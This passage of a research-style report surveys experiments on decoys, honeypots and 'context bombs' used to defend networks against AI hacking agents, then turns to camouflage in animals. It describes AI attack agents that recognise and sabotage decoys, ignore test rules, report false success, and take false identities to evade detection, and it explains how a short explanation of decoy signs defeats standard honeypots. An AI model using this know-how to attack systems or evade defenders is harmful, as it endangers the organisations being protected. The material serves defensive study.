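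*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with a decoy that grows during the attack. It starts with a fake maintenance login, which the system advertises where attackers usually look. An agent that logs in finds what seems to be an ordinary computer. If it opens a settings file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one, perhaps with the address and password of a database. The database is also fake, and the model creates it only if the agent tries to connect. A separate program records every invented fact and rejects new ones that contradict earlier ones, so a file has the same contents when the agent reads it again. The researchers trained the small model on the fakes that had kept a simulated attacker exploring for longest.

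The researchers tested this on 15 web applications with known flaws. The four attackers ran on GPT-5.4, GLM-5.3, MiniMax M3 and Claude Opus 4.6, making 60 pairings of attacker and application. Each attacker had three attempts per application, with up to 200 actions per attempt, and the application counted as exploited if any attempt worked.

| Defence | Attacker's actions spent on the decoy | Pairings in which the real application was exploited |
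|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29 of 60 |
| 13 fixed traps | – | 29 of 60 |
| Honeypot with scripted replies | 16% | 19 of 60 |
| Honeypot with replies from a language model | 28% | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 50% | 0 of 60 |

The fixed traps, which were of the kinds used in Mantis and *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, no longer prevented anything. Most either were unrelated to what the agent was trying at the time or led nowhere after one or two checks.

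AgentSnare left the real application just as vulnerable as before, and the agents kept returning to it. Part of its success probably comes from the limit of 200 actions. If the decoy takes half of them, about 100 remain for attacking the application. An attacker allowed 400 actions would still have about 200, as many as agents that faced no decoy had in the test. Wang, Zhao and colleagues did not test this higher limit. The decoy also misled the agents about whether they had succeeded. Of the 724 times they announced that they had completed their task, 648 relied on evidence from the decoy. A criminal who believed such a report might stop the attack.

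Tracebit, the company that sells decoys, ran a larger test in Amazon's cloud, described in *Making attacking agents pay* (2026). Agents running seven models started with a low-privilege login and had two hours to steal data, run code or gain more privileges. Ordinary canaries were in place in every run, but nobody responded to the alarms. With only these canaries, agents achieved at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs. When the researchers added nine kinds of misleading material, agents succeeded in 13 of 70 runs.

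The most effective single addition for which Tracebit gives detailed figures was a fake security report that described the real targets as canaries. It reduced the number of runs in which four of the models reached an objective from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Other additions only delayed the models. A fake trail of encrypted files raised GLM 5.3's average time to its first objective from 4 minutes to 31, but the model still succeeded in all ten runs. Even with all nine additions, OpenAI's Astra succeeded in 8 of 10 runs. Tracebit has a commercial interest in these results, although it published the unfavourable ones too.

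### Moving the attacker to a copy

Roh and colleagues didn't rely on the attacker preferring the decoy. They used decoys to identify it, and then took the real application away.

Before the attack, two Claude Opus 4.8 agents prepare the defence. The first reads the application's code and lists up to ten places an attacker is likely to target. The second designs decoys, such as fake pages and passwords. Neither is told what the flaw is. Preparing one application typically took 7 to 16 minutes and cost a little over $2.

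During the attack, a simple program called a router checks each visitor's requests. It treats a visitor as an attacker if they use a fake password, open a decoy, or send attack code to one of the listed places. The router then sends that request, and all the visitor's later ones, to an isolated copy of the application with its own fake secret.

Roh and colleagues tested the defence on 40 web applications with known flaws, then on 20 new ones that they hadn't used while designing it. The attack framework ARTEX ran on DeepSeek V4-Flash, from a family of models that criminals often use with ARTEX. A third version of the experiment gave the defence stricter rules for identifying attackers and an AI model that added decoys to the copy during the attack. The table shows how many real applications each attacker compromised.

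| Attacker and targets | No defence | Decoys and router | Stricter rules and live AI added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 applications | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new applications | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are less certain than they look, because each attacker tried each application only once per version. In the middle column, only 31 of ARTEX's 40 runs on the original applications were valid, mainly because it broke the rules in seven by using a web tool. It didn't compromise the real application in those seven runs either. Of the applications ARTEX had compromised without a defence, 30 also had a valid run against the basic defence. It failed on all 30, but with a sample that small, its true success rate could be as high as 11.6%.

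The results for Claude Opus 4.8 have a different weakness. The researchers developed the defence on the same 40 applications, using notes on how Opus attacked them, and Opus also planned the decoys. This should have favoured the defence, yet Opus still got through five times. ARTEX's results on the 20 new applications are better evidence that the method works on targets it wasn't designed for.

### Why a moved exploit is still a threat

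In these runs, ARTEX broke into the copies of 14 of the original 40 applications and 12 of the 20 new ones. With no defence, it had broken into the real versions of 20 of the original applications and 15 of the new ones. The defence mostly redirected attacks to the copies, and did much less to prevent ARTEX from finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it.

Suppose the clinic's appointment website has a flaw that nobody has noticed. An exploit for the flaw is useless once the technician fixes it, but if the router only moves the intruder to a copy of the website, the flaw remains and the intruder leaves with a working exploit. It could use the exploit against another clinic that runs the same software, or come back and try it on the real website.

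Moving the intruder to a copy also lets the technician study the attack and fix the flaw before the intruder returns. The intruder may not realise that it needs to return. On 30 of the 120 tasks in which it faced decoys, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine, and in 20 of those cases no exploit had worked. Opus 4.8, however, never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

The main remaining risk is that an exploit reaches the real application before the router identifies the attacker. The router responds almost instantly, so this risk depends on how soon the attacker reveals itself. On the original applications, ARTEX did so after a median of six requests and 27 seconds. In 2 of the 31 valid runs, some requests carrying attack code reached the real application before the router identified ARTEX, though none succeeded. In another run, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to a page that didn't exist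 before it opened a decoy.

The AI planners listed the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans. Where they missed it, the defence depended on ARTEX setting off an alarm somewhere else first. ARTEX did so in all six such cases where it had succeeded without a defence and had a valid run. But an attacker that already has a working exploit doesn't need to explore. If it came back looking like a new visitor, the router would probably catch it at once where the plan covered the flaw, but might miss it otherwise.

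The experiment couldn't test this, because every attacker had its own separate connection and the router could always identify it. Roh and colleagues call this the assumption most exposed to failure. They also didn't compare moving an attacker to the copy with blocking it. In their set-up, blocking would have protected the real applications equally well, since either method stops the attacker from reaching them again. The copy is worth the extra resources if the defender learns about the flaw from it, or if attackers are less likely to return after apparently succeeding than after being blocked.

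### What decoys add to hardening

These experiments compared decoys with leaving a flaw open. A defender who knows about a flaw would normally fix it, so Ghifiardi tested whether decoys still help once the flaw is fixed.

A small language model with 4 billion parameters attacked three versions of a small records service, 20 times each. In the first version, a page for developers leaked the key to the records. The second version removed the page, and the third replaced the real key with a fake one. Anyone who used the fake key lost access for 15 minutes.

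| Version | Records stolen | Intruder cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leak left open | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced with a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Hardening removed the leak and stopped every theft in the experiment, so adding the fake key could not reduce thefts further. The fake key did identify and remove the intruder in 19 sessions, which hardening alone couldn't do. If the clinic fixed one leak, an unnoticed intruder could still look for another, whereas an alarm would alert the technician to search for the intruder.

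This evidence comes from one planted flaw in one artificial service. Ghifiardi told the model where to look, and a frontier model might have found another way in after the leak was gone. Even for this small model, 20 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%. The defender also knew exactly what to fix, unlike the planners in Roh and colleagues' experiment or a clinic facing an AI that finds unreported flaws. Decoys have the most to add when defenders don't know what to fix, but no experiment has yet compared them in that situation with an equally quick system that detects and blocks attackers without fakes.

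### Why the results differ

The success rates below aren't directly comparable, because the targets, attackers and time limits differed. They still show how much the results depended on what the defence did with the attacker.

| Experiment | Could the attacker reach the real flaw? | What the defence did | Attackers' success without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentTrap* | Yes | Answered from a decoy | 96% | 79% |
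| Tracebit | Yes | Planted misleading material | 99% | 19% |
| *AgentSnare* | Yes | Extended the decoy during the attack | 48% | 0% |
| Roh and colleagues, ARTEX on new applications | Until the router identified it | Moved the attacker to a copy | 75% | 0% |
| Ghifiardi | No | Removed the leak and cut off the intruder | 100% | 0% |

When the real flaw stays open, whether decoys protect the system depends on how hard the flaw is to exploit. AgentTrap's flaw was easy, and agents almost always succeeded when there was no defense. An agent that needs only 20 of its 200 actions can waste 100 and still get in. The applications in the AgentSnare test were harder to exploit, so losing half its actions probably hurt an attacker more. If the defender closes the route or moves the attacker away from it, protection no longer depends on the attacker running out of time or money.

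The position of the bait also matters. In an early trial, Ghifiardi put decoys beside the leaked key. A model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored them all, read the real key, and exported the records in six requests. It didn't need to explore because the first thing it found was enough. The trial had only one session for each arrangement of decoys, but it led Ghifiardi to put the fake key where the leak had been, so that an intruder looking for the leak would find the bait instead.

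*Perry* found the same problem with scripted attackers on a 50-machine network modelled on the one hackers breached at the credit agency Equifax. Decoys delayed an attacker by 49% when it had to search the network, but by only 2.5% when it already knew the layout. The attacker that knew the layout went straight to the data and touched decoys only after it had copied everything. Both results are reasons to put decoys where an attacker has to look.

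An attacker's contact with a decoy protects real systems only if it triggers a response. In Tracebit's test, almost every run succeeded despite the canaries because nobody acted on the alarms. *Webinar* (Brucato, 2026) describes an earlier Tracebit study of 951 attacks by ten models. In 95.9% of the successful attacks, canaries gave a warning before the attacker's first critical action. The median warning came eight minutes before that action.

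*Perry* also found that most of the protection from decoys came from detecting and responding to their use. Two scripted attackers each attacked five networks and, without decoys, achieved about 87% of their goals on average. Adding ten honeypots and 50 fake passwords cut this only to 75%. It fell to 11% when monitoring software also detected use of the decoys, so that the defence could react.

The defender has to know whom to cut off. In the laboratory, each attacker was a separate client with a known identity. On the clinic's network, an intruder may be working through a receptionist's computer, and several people may share one internet address. Cutting off that computer or address would also stop the work of staff who use it. A mistake could be worse with Roh and colleagues' router, which never sends a visitor back to the real application. If it mistook a doctor for an attacker, the doctor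 would keep entering notes into a copy that nobody else reads. The router made no such mistake in 117 checks with an automated visitor, but that visitor only followed links and never logged in, searched or uploaded anything.

AI assistants make identification even harder. In one of Ghifiardi's later tests, the legitimate agent was working alongside several attacking agents and lost its access by using a planted fake key, which it had found on the page where the leak had been. In another test, with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the fake key and left it alone. These are single trials with small models, so they give little indication of how often this would happen. But a clinic that gives AI assistants access to its network can no longer assume that anyone who uses a fake password is an intruder.

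## Whether more capable or forewarned attackers see through decoys

To avoid a decoy, an intruder has to know that decoys may be present, recognise the one in front of it, and then leave it alone. It can succeed at one step and fail at the next. The red-teamers in the Tularosa study who had heard that there might be deception still could not tell which machines were fake. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most experiments on AI attackers, the attacker had no help recognising decoys. A real attacker may have plenty of help, because researchers publish the signs that give common decoys away.

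### What an explanation of the signs is worth

In September 2026, Cordeiro and colleagues compared two versions of an attack program called Rouxii. Both used the same three freely downloadable models, the same tools and the same targets. One version received only the raw results from its tools, while the other also received an explanation of the known signs of a decoy. The researchers ran each version against 1,008 decoys over twelve rounds. Including tests of two older attack programs, the study produced 1,544 attack reports.

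| Model | Decoys recognised without the explanation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 14% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.6 (27 billion) | 16% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion) | 26% | 91% |
| All three | 19% | 97% |

The explanation also reduced how often the models mistook the experiment's one real service for a decoy, from 4.9% of cases to 0.7%.

Both versions of the models had at least one known sign of a decoy available in more than 99% of verdicts, but without the explanation they usually failed to identify the decoy. Unaided, they did best on decoys that imitated an ordinary remote login service, recognising 68% of them, and worst on imitations of industrial equipment, recognising 11%. This suggests that they lacked knowledge more than skill. An attacker can supply that knowledge by pasting a few paragraphs into a prompt, which is much easier than training a better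 model.

Attackers without the explanation also wasted time. PentestGPT, one of the older programs, recognised 11% of the decoys and reached no proper verdict on 62%, mostly because it got stuck waiting for replies. With its slowest model, it averaged about 149 minutes per run, compared with about five minutes for Rouxii without the explanation.

The tested decoys were well-known open-source products, and the explanation covered those same products. The 97% therefore applies to an attacker that has studied the defender's brand of decoy. It is weak evidence of how well the same attacker would do against a decoy that nobody has written about. Cordeiro and colleagues also had no real industrial equipment to test, so they could not measure how often the models would misclassify it as a decoy.

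### How recognition changes the odds

Suppose an intruder recognises a share h of the d decoys on a network, and wrongly rejects a share f of the r real machines. The chance that the first machine it accepts as real is actually real is

r(1 − f) / [r(1 − f) + d(1 − h)].

If nobody can tell the real machines from the decoys, h and f are zero and this reduces to the simple decoy ratio, r / (r + d). The table applies Rouxii's rates to a network with 10 real machines and 90 decoys.

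| Attacker | Decoys it accepts as real | Chance that the first machine it accepts is real |
|---|---|---|
| Can't tell them apart | 90 | 10% |
| Rouxii without the explanation | 73 | 12% |
| Rouxii with the explanation | 2.6 | 79% |

The defender would need more than 2,500 decoys of the same kind to bring the last figure back down to 12%. Replacing the 90 decoys with ones the attacker hasn't studied would probably take fewer resources.

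An intruder still has to probe a machine to judge whether it is a decoy. Rouxii's models judged each service only after their tools had sent requests to it. When 90 machines in 100 are decoys, the first one an intruder probes will be a decoy nine times in ten, however much the intruder knows. An intruder with the explanation will on average probe and reject about six decoys before it accepts its first target, while one without it will usually accept the first machine it tries. Knowing the signs therefore keeps an intruder from attacking fakes, but it may give the technician more alarms. In the Tularosa study, warned participants also set off more decoy alerts than unwarned ones.

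This helps the clinic only if brief contact with a decoy is enough to trigger an alarm. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet-wide survey that identified 7,605 decoys by sending each a single packet. Nobody would notice such a packet on the open internet, where stray packets are common, but it could be enough to trigger an alarm inside the clinic's network, where they are rare. An alarm triggered only by a login might miss an intruder that recognised the decoy and moved on without logging in.

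Attackers can also target the decoys they recognise. Cordeiro and colleagues found flaws that let an attacker disable or mislead some of the decoys, and reported the flaws to the developers. When the researchers gave the models the means to sabotage decoys the models had recognised, the version with the explanation chose to do so 99% of the time. A clinic that relies on decoys has to patch and isolate them like any other software, and check that they still work.

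### Making decoys harder to recognise

Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed research on honeypots and language models. They found four broad kinds of giveaway that have persisted even as the details change. Some come from neglect. In one study they describe, researchers used 20 signatures of default responses to find more than 19,000 decoys on the internet. In another, changing a popular decoy's default settings made it significantly harder to detect.

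A language model can fill a decoy with plausible files and invent replies to commands its designers never anticipated, but Bridges and colleagues expect an intelligent attacker to find inconsistencies that better text cannot remove. They concluded that AI-powered decoys are best suited to automated agents, because the decoys are too expensive to use on simple scripted attacks and not convincing enough for skilled people. Rouxii's results are evidence against using standard decoys on automated agents, but those decoys did not use language models.

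*Honeyval* (2026) describes a test of AI-powered decoys against AI agents. The agents flagged each decoy web application as fake more often than they flagged real ones. But they recognised decoys powered by a language model less often than decoys that followed fixed rules, and most agents spent longer interacting with the language-model decoys.

A decoy may also give itself away by what it asks for. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, tried two ways of getting an attacking agent to name its own model. One was a planted message that told the agent to report its identity, and the other made naming the model a routine step in opening a connection. All 21 agents in the runs they counted recognised the planted message as an attempt to manipulate them, and 12 of them concluded from it that the machine was a trap. No agent treated the routine step as hostile during the attack,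 although two of nine cited it when the researchers asked them afterwards. (The researchers left out 20 runs in which the agent had found out that the laboratory machine's name contained the word "trap".)

Pasquini and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to design their traps automatically. The model built a trap, the researchers' system ran attacks against the trap, and the attacking agents then answered questions about whether they had suspected anything. Another agent used their answers to improve the next version. A defender could use this process to make decoys that don't match any published description. The researchers consider this necessary because they think every deception technique loses value as people learn about it.

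### Recognising a trap and attacking it anyway

An agent that recognises a decoy doesn't always avoid it. Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026), in *Hacking the Hackers*, summarise the test in which the security company Horizon3.ai gave the Honeyquest texts to 21 models. They also examined the models' written reasoning. When a model identified a trap in its reasoning, it still marked the trap for attack 73% of the time and avoided it only 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised a trap in 98% of its reasoning and Llama 4 Maverick in only 10%, yet they fell for similar shares of the traps, 73% and 68%. Across the 21 models, recognising traps was almost uncorrelated with avoiding them.

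The test gave the models little reason to avoid suspected bait. Marking a line of text carried no penalty, so even a small chance of success made it worthwhile. A model that thought a password file was 95% likely to be bait could still reasonably mark it. Prinos and colleagues conclude that obvious bait makes a good alarm against AI attackers, but a questionnaire can't show whether those attackers would still take the bait if they expected an alarm to end the attack.

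Some evidence comes from live attacks in the Pasquini test, where the agents that recognised the planted message kept attacking, including those that had called the machine a trap. But they told their operators about it, and one recommended flagging the trap in the final report. An intruder that trips an alarm this way may lose its access, but its operator learns something about the clinic's decoys that could help with the next attack.

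Rouxii's models were more cautious. When reminded that decoys were present, they still chose to attack 27% of the decoys they had recognised without the explanation and 21% of those they had recognised with it. Some of these choices may have been deliberate sabotage. The figures may also be lower because the question asked for the model's next action and offered avoidance as an answer, whereas a model in the Honeyquest test could mark everything.

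The reminder also changed the models' plans. Without the explanation, they decided to avoid 23% of the targets they had planned to attack, compared with 40% when they had the explanation. Those targets included both real services and decoys, so some of these changes may have protected real systems.

Developers can also build caution into an attack agent. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) describes agents that use signs of deception to decide whether a machine is worth more effort. The tendency of today's models to attack traps they have recognised may therefore come more from their instructions than from a lasting weakness. But if an agent avoids whatever looks suspicious, the defender can also make real machines look like decoys.

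### Recovering after taking the bait

Taking the bait may do an attacker little harm if it soon returns to the real target and nobody responds to the alarm. Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLSD*, measured this by adding bait to web applications they had built for the test. Each application had a real flaw that led to a secret code, and the bait never blocked that route. The researchers tried 14 kinds of bait, one at a time, without warning the agents. They counted an agent as having taken the bait if it requested a fake page or used a fake token at least once.

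The table covers the three models that faced all 14 kinds. The first column of results comes from 25 attempts per model without any bait.

| Model | Solved without bait present | Took the bait | Solved after taking it | Solved without taking it | Median steps spent on fake pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 24 of 25 | 57% | 87% | 85% | About 4 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 22 of 25 | 39% | 70% | 92% | About 4 |
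| GPT-OSS 120B | 19 of 25 | 47% | 28% | 65% | About 14 |

DeepSeek fell for the decoys most often but seemed to be set back least. It would visit a fake page, do some extra reasoning, and return to the real application. GPT-OSS fell for them less often but stayed on the fake pages more than three times as long as DeepSeek, and it rarely recovered.

Part of this difference may arise because an agent that is already struggling explores more pages and so has more chances to touch a fake one. Failing could therefore lead an agent to take the bait, as well as the bait causing it to fail. Comparing runs with and without bait avoids this problem. With the two most damaging families of bait, which drew the agent towards a false goal or a tempting page, GPT-OSS typically lost between half and two-thirds of its successes, while Gemma lost almost none.

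Bait also slowed successful attacks. Agents that still found the code typically needed about 20 more turns and 2,000 more tokens of reasoning. In the clearest case, a misleading error page raised the turns Gemma needed on one application from about 10 to about 49, although Gemma still succeeded in all five attempts. GPT-5, which solved the most applications without bait, also succeeded less often with it. Because of cost, GPT-5 was tested only on the five kinds of bait that had hurt the other models most.

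The agent never touched the bait in about half the runs, so one piece of bait on a website would be an unreliable alarm. Spreading more bait around seems to help. *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* (2026), from the decoy company Tracebit, reports that ARTEX touched at least one canary in each of 59 runs in Amazon's cloud, usually within five minutes.

### Whether stronger models resist better

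Newer models often fell for fewer traps in the Honeyquest test. Claude Opus 4.6 fell for 92% of them, compared with 77% for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Opus 4.8. The rate for OpenAI's models dropped from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5, but the rate for Moonshot's Kimi rose from 61% for K2 Thinking to 92% for K2.5. Every model fell for traps far more often than humans, who averaged 37%.

Stronger models may be better at checking what they find. In Roh and colleagues' experiment, ARTEX, running on a cheap DeepSeek model, sometimes mistook planted secrets for real ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 never did. The two models also ran with different attack software, which could explain some of the difference.

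The best comparison on a live system is the October test in Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, which ran seven models against nine kinds of misleading material. Tracebit runs each technique ten times per model and compares it with matched runs with the same prompt and time limit. With all nine techniques in place, Astra still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs, while the other six models together did so in 5 of 60. Tracebit sells decoys, and ten runs can give only a rough success rate.

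The attackers differed even more in how they responded to the fake security report. It stopped GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek in almost every run. Some of these agents believed its claim that the real targets were canaries, and gave up on targets they could have exploited. But Astra reached its objectives sooner with the report than without it. One possible reason is that the report had to name the real targets to protect them, which helped an attacker that didn't believe it. If so, a false warning about real machines is riskier than a fake password, which doesn't reveal where the real one is.

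The full set of additions still made Astra's runs nearly nine times as long and cut the number of objectives it completed per run by more than half. The run times include work Astra did after reaching an objective, so the fakes didn't necessarily keep it from the data for nine times as long. The test's two-hour limit is far more than the 15 to 20 minutes an agent usually needs to take over the environment without deception, but an intruder with a whole weekend might have completed the remaining objectives.

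The attacks also became more expensive. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports that the cost of a successful attack rose 23-fold. Tracebit's figure for cost per objective combines six models and includes money spent on failed runs, so much of the rise probably came from models that had stopped succeeding. The fakes delayed Astra and made its attacks more expensive, but they usually didn't prevent a breach.

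Some traps depend on a feature that an attacker can remove. Tracebit's earliest context bombs were short texts designed to make a model refuse to continue by triggering its safety rules. A reader of Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) asked how they would work on "abliterated" models, whose refusals have been deliberately removed. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* (2026) reports a new text that stopped both the original Qwen3.8-27B and an abliterated version without relying on a refusal. Across 82 attack runs, the original model gained administrator control in 20.5% of its runs and the abliterated versions in 2.3% of theirs, so removing the refusals seems to have made this model a worse attacker. The tests used one fairly small model, and other ways of removing refusals might do less damage.

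### Finding out which model is attacking

A false report that stops Kimi may help Astra, so a defender would benefit from knowing which model it faces. Pasquini and colleagues designed traps to identify the model. To get something useful, such as a password, the agent has to name its model and write short texts that an office might require, such as a justification for a change. If the name is missing or obviously false, the defender compares the agent's writing with samples from known models.

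Using both clues, Pasquini and colleagues identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs on two traps. Accuracy hardly fell when the attacker had a task the system hadn't seen before. A separate trap identified the harness (the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands) from four candidates in 92% of runs. It relied on how each harness handles slow replies and secret values, so the agent didn't have to reveal anything in words.

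An attacker that knows about these traps can tell its agent to give a false name. When the researchers did this with six models, the agents gave the false name in 92% of runs, and identification by name fell from 95% to 8%. Identification by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. When the defender ignored any name for which it had no writing samples, the combined accuracy of the two methods rose from 8% to 79%. An attacker could respond by giving the name of a model for which the defender has samples, or by having a different model write the texts.

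The identification comes only after the agent has spent some time in the trap, and by then the technician should already have an alarm. It is therefore more useful for deciding what to do next than for detecting the intruder. It could inform choices such as whether to keep the intruder busy with more fakes or disconnect it at once. It could also help defenders recognise a returning attacker that has changed its address but not its model, although many unrelated attackers may use the same model.

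## What camouflage arms races in nature show

Researchers began testing decoys on AI attackers only about two years ago, too recently to show how a contest between hiding and searching develops over many rounds. Biologists have studied such contests for more than a century. Moths and grasshoppers survive even though the birds that hunt them have much larger brains and learn from experience. Many of these prey species come in several colours or patterns. Their survival doesn't prove that this variety helps, because a species that breeds fast enough can withstand heavy losses, but experiments can test how much it helps.

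### Why rare forms survive

Camouflage makes an animal hard to notice, often by matching its colours to the background. *The adaptive value of camouflage and colour change in a polymorphic prawn* (Duarte, Stevens and Flores, 2018) reports two-hour trials of its effect with live prawns and seahorses. The seahorses ate 49.4% of pink prawns on brown seaweed but only 35.6% on red seaweed, which the pink prawns matched well. Brown prawns were a mediocre match for both seaweeds, and the seahorses ate about half of them on each.

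According to a model of seahorse vision, pink prawns were more than twice as conspicuous as brown ones on brown seaweed, yet seahorses ate both at about the same rate. The brown prawns' mediocre match to the seaweed apparently protected them no better than the pink prawns' bad one. A records server that only roughly resembles a printer may gain just as little from its disguise.

Predators also learn what to look for. A bird that has just found several grey moths gets better at spotting them and tends to overlook brown ones. Biologists call this learned attention a search image. It leads to apostatic selection, in which natural selection favours rare forms because predators concentrate on common ones.

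Suppose 90 grey moths and 10 brown ones live in a wood, all equally well camouflaged. The birds mostly meet grey moths, so they form a search image for grey and find half of the grey moths but only a tenth of the brown. That leaves 45 grey and 9 brown. If the survivors breed back up to 100 in the same proportions, there will be about 83 grey moths and 17 brown. The brown share keeps growing until brown moths are common enough for the birds to look for them instead, and then grey has the advantage.

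The two colours are equally easy to see in this example, so the rare moths are safer only because the birds are looking for the common colour. A clinic that runs unusual software can benefit in the same way while attackers write tools for the common products, but the benefit shrinks if many other clinics switch to the same software.

### Moths that evolved under attack

In Bond and Kamil's *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey* (2002), four captive blue jays hunted digital moths on a computer screen. The moths were small grey triangles on a speckled background, and the jays got a food pellet for each one they pecked. Every generation had 200 moths, and each moth appeared once. Moths that the jays overlooked were 2.5 times as likely to breed as the average moth they found. A program then mixed the parents' genes and added random mutations. The researchers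 ran the experiment three times from the same starting population, for 100 generations each time.

By the end, the moths matched the background 29% better on the researchers' scale, and their patterns were 95% more varied. To test whether having a rare pattern had helped moths survive the jays, Bond and Kamil bred two comparison sets of moths without birds. In one set, the parents were a random sample. In the other, a moth's chance of breeding depended on how well camouflaged it was, but not on how rare its pattern was. All three populations hunted by jays became more varied than this second set, which is good evidence that rarity itself protected moths.

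However, the moths in the second set were better camouflaged. The jays concentrated on common patterns, which probably allowed rare moths with mediocre camouflage to survive. More variety can therefore mean worse concealment, much as running three operating systems leaves the clinic's technician less time to secure each one.

The jays were more likely to miss a well-camouflaged moth if it looked unlike the last one they had found, but this made no significant difference for more conspicuous moths. In an earlier experiment by Bond and Kamil, one new pattern was so hard to find that it drove every other pattern extinct. Variety added little once a single pattern could hide well enough by itself. By analogy, making a server unusual protects it much less than securing it does.

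The jays improved too. Their accuracy stayed about the same during each run, even though the moths were getting harder to find, and it rose from one run to the next. The birds kept the skill they had gained when the experiment started again with the original moths. An attacker would likewise keep its general skill when the clinic rebuilt its network, even if everything it knew about the old network was out of date.

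### What a mixed group gains

The jays saw one moth at a time, but an intruder often sees many machines at once. *Colour Polymorphism Protects Prey Individuals and Populations Against Predation* (Karpestam, Merilaita and Forsman, 2016) tested groups of prey by having 70 volunteers search photographs of burnt and unburnt ground for grasshoppers. Each person searched four groups of 12, which contained one, two, three or four colour forms. The volunteers found 70% of the grasshoppers overall, but all 12 in only 14% of the groups.

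More varied groups lost fewer members and were less likely to be wiped out. Most of the benefit came from adding a second form. Karpestam and colleagues suggest this is because a searcher has to divide its attention among the forms. Adding a second form cuts the attention available for each from 100% to 50%, while a third cuts it only to 33% and a fourth to 25%.

The benefit was uneven across the five forms in the experiment. Only a striped form was significantly safer in mixed groups, and the best-camouflaged forms tended to gain least. This doesn't quite match the behaviour of the jays, which missed unusual moths only when the moths were well camouflaged. Perhaps the best-camouflaged grasshoppers were already so safe that mixing could add little. In an earlier field study with pastry baits and wild birds, groups of four colours were no less likely to be wiped out than groups of one colour.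 Karpestam and colleagues point out that the pastry was easy to see, so variety may have helped less.

### Patterns that resist learning

Some types of camouflage are harder to learn to see through than others. Disruptive camouflage uses strong markings that cross the edge of an animal's body and break up its outline. Troscianko, Skelhorn and Stevens (2018), in *Camouflage strategies interfere differently with observer search images*, compared it with background matching and with "distractive" marks, which are meant to draw the eye away from the outline. They asked 360 people to find triangles hidden on photographs of tree bark. No two triangles looked the same, so people had to learn to see through a type of camouflage rather than recognise one target.

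After 32 practice rounds, people usually got faster, even when the types of camouflage kept alternating. The exception was when they faced a run of disruptive triangles. People who had practised on disruptive and background-matching triangles did not significantly improve, and those who had practised on disruptive and distractive ones got slower. Switching between types made much less difference, and significantly slowed people down only when they went from distractive triangles to disruptive ones.

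This suggests that removing the clues a searcher relies on works better than rotating between disguises that each have their own clues. For decoys, making the real and fake machines respond in the same way would help more than switching from one recognisable brand to another.

Changing the disguise can still delay the searcher. Troscianko, Nokelainen and colleagues (2021), in *Variable crab camouflage patterns defeat search image formation*, put photographs of real shore crabs into an online game, which people played 1,751 times. Players saw the same crab several times in a row, then a different one. If the new crab was the same broad type, such as green or mottled, they took 13% longer to find it than the one before. If it was another type, they took 28% longer, or about three-quarters of a second.

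Surprisingly, the delay didn't depend on how different the two types looked. Players found it hard to switch to pale or disruptively patterned crabs, whichever type they had seen before. They failed to find the crab in time in only about 4% of cases. The researchers think even a short delay could save a crab from a wild bird that glances at a patch of ground and moves on. A short delay would help much less against an intruder that examines every machine.

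### Results from the wild

Screen experiments can't reproduce natural light or the behaviour of wild predators, so Briolat, Hancock and Troscianko (2024) evolved patterns outdoors in *Adapting genetic algorithms for artificial evolution of visual patterns*. They printed the patterns on small plastic shells, hid food underneath, and laid them in trays of gravel on a university campus. Crows found the shells in one run, and a single robin found most of them in the other. The patterns that the birds attacked last were used to breed the next generation. Over 11 to 16 generations, the birds encountered 1,296 shells.

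The patterns became better at breaking up the shells' outlines, but other improvements were small and inconsistent. In one population, the average colour difference between shells and gravel fell from 10.3 units to 9.3, but a bird can probably see a difference as small as one to three units. Some populations became worse matches for the gravel in colour or pattern.

To find out why, Briolat and colleagues repeated the experiment on screens with 12 volunteers. When the first patterns could be almost any colour, they evolved no better camouflage than patterns that bred at random. The researchers concluded that people learned faster than the camouflage improved. When the first patterns used only colours found in the gravel, their camouflage improved on every measure, and volunteers took longer to find them. Choosing at random among a few good options works better than choosing among many mostly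 bad ones, as it did for the simulated power grid.

The weak field results don't prove that wild birds generally defeat evolving camouflage. Each population had only 24 shells per generation, compared with Bond and Kamil's 200 moths, and far fewer generations to improve.

Studies of wild animals have also produced mixed evidence about whether predation gives rare forms an advantage. *Color polymorphism in a land snail Cepaea nemoralis* (Surmacki, Ożarowska-Nowicka and Rosin, 2013) cites findings on both sides for one of the most studied species, a snail with yellow, pink or brown shells. Its colours may also vary because each suits a different part of the habitat. That variety need not make the snail unpredictable, because a bird that knows the habitat can guess the colour. Similarly, much of the software on a hospital network varies because scanners, door locks and laptops do different jobs,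 so an intruder that knows what a machine does can often guess what it runs.

### Egg signatures against a near-perfect copy

Some animals face forgery, which is closer to what an intruder does with a stolen identity. The African cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of another bird, the fork-tailed drongo, and leaves it to raise the chick. Drongos throw out eggs they recognise as foreign. Each female drongo's eggs have a kind of signature, a colour and pattern that stay the same all her life but vary between females, from plain white to blotched reddish-brown.

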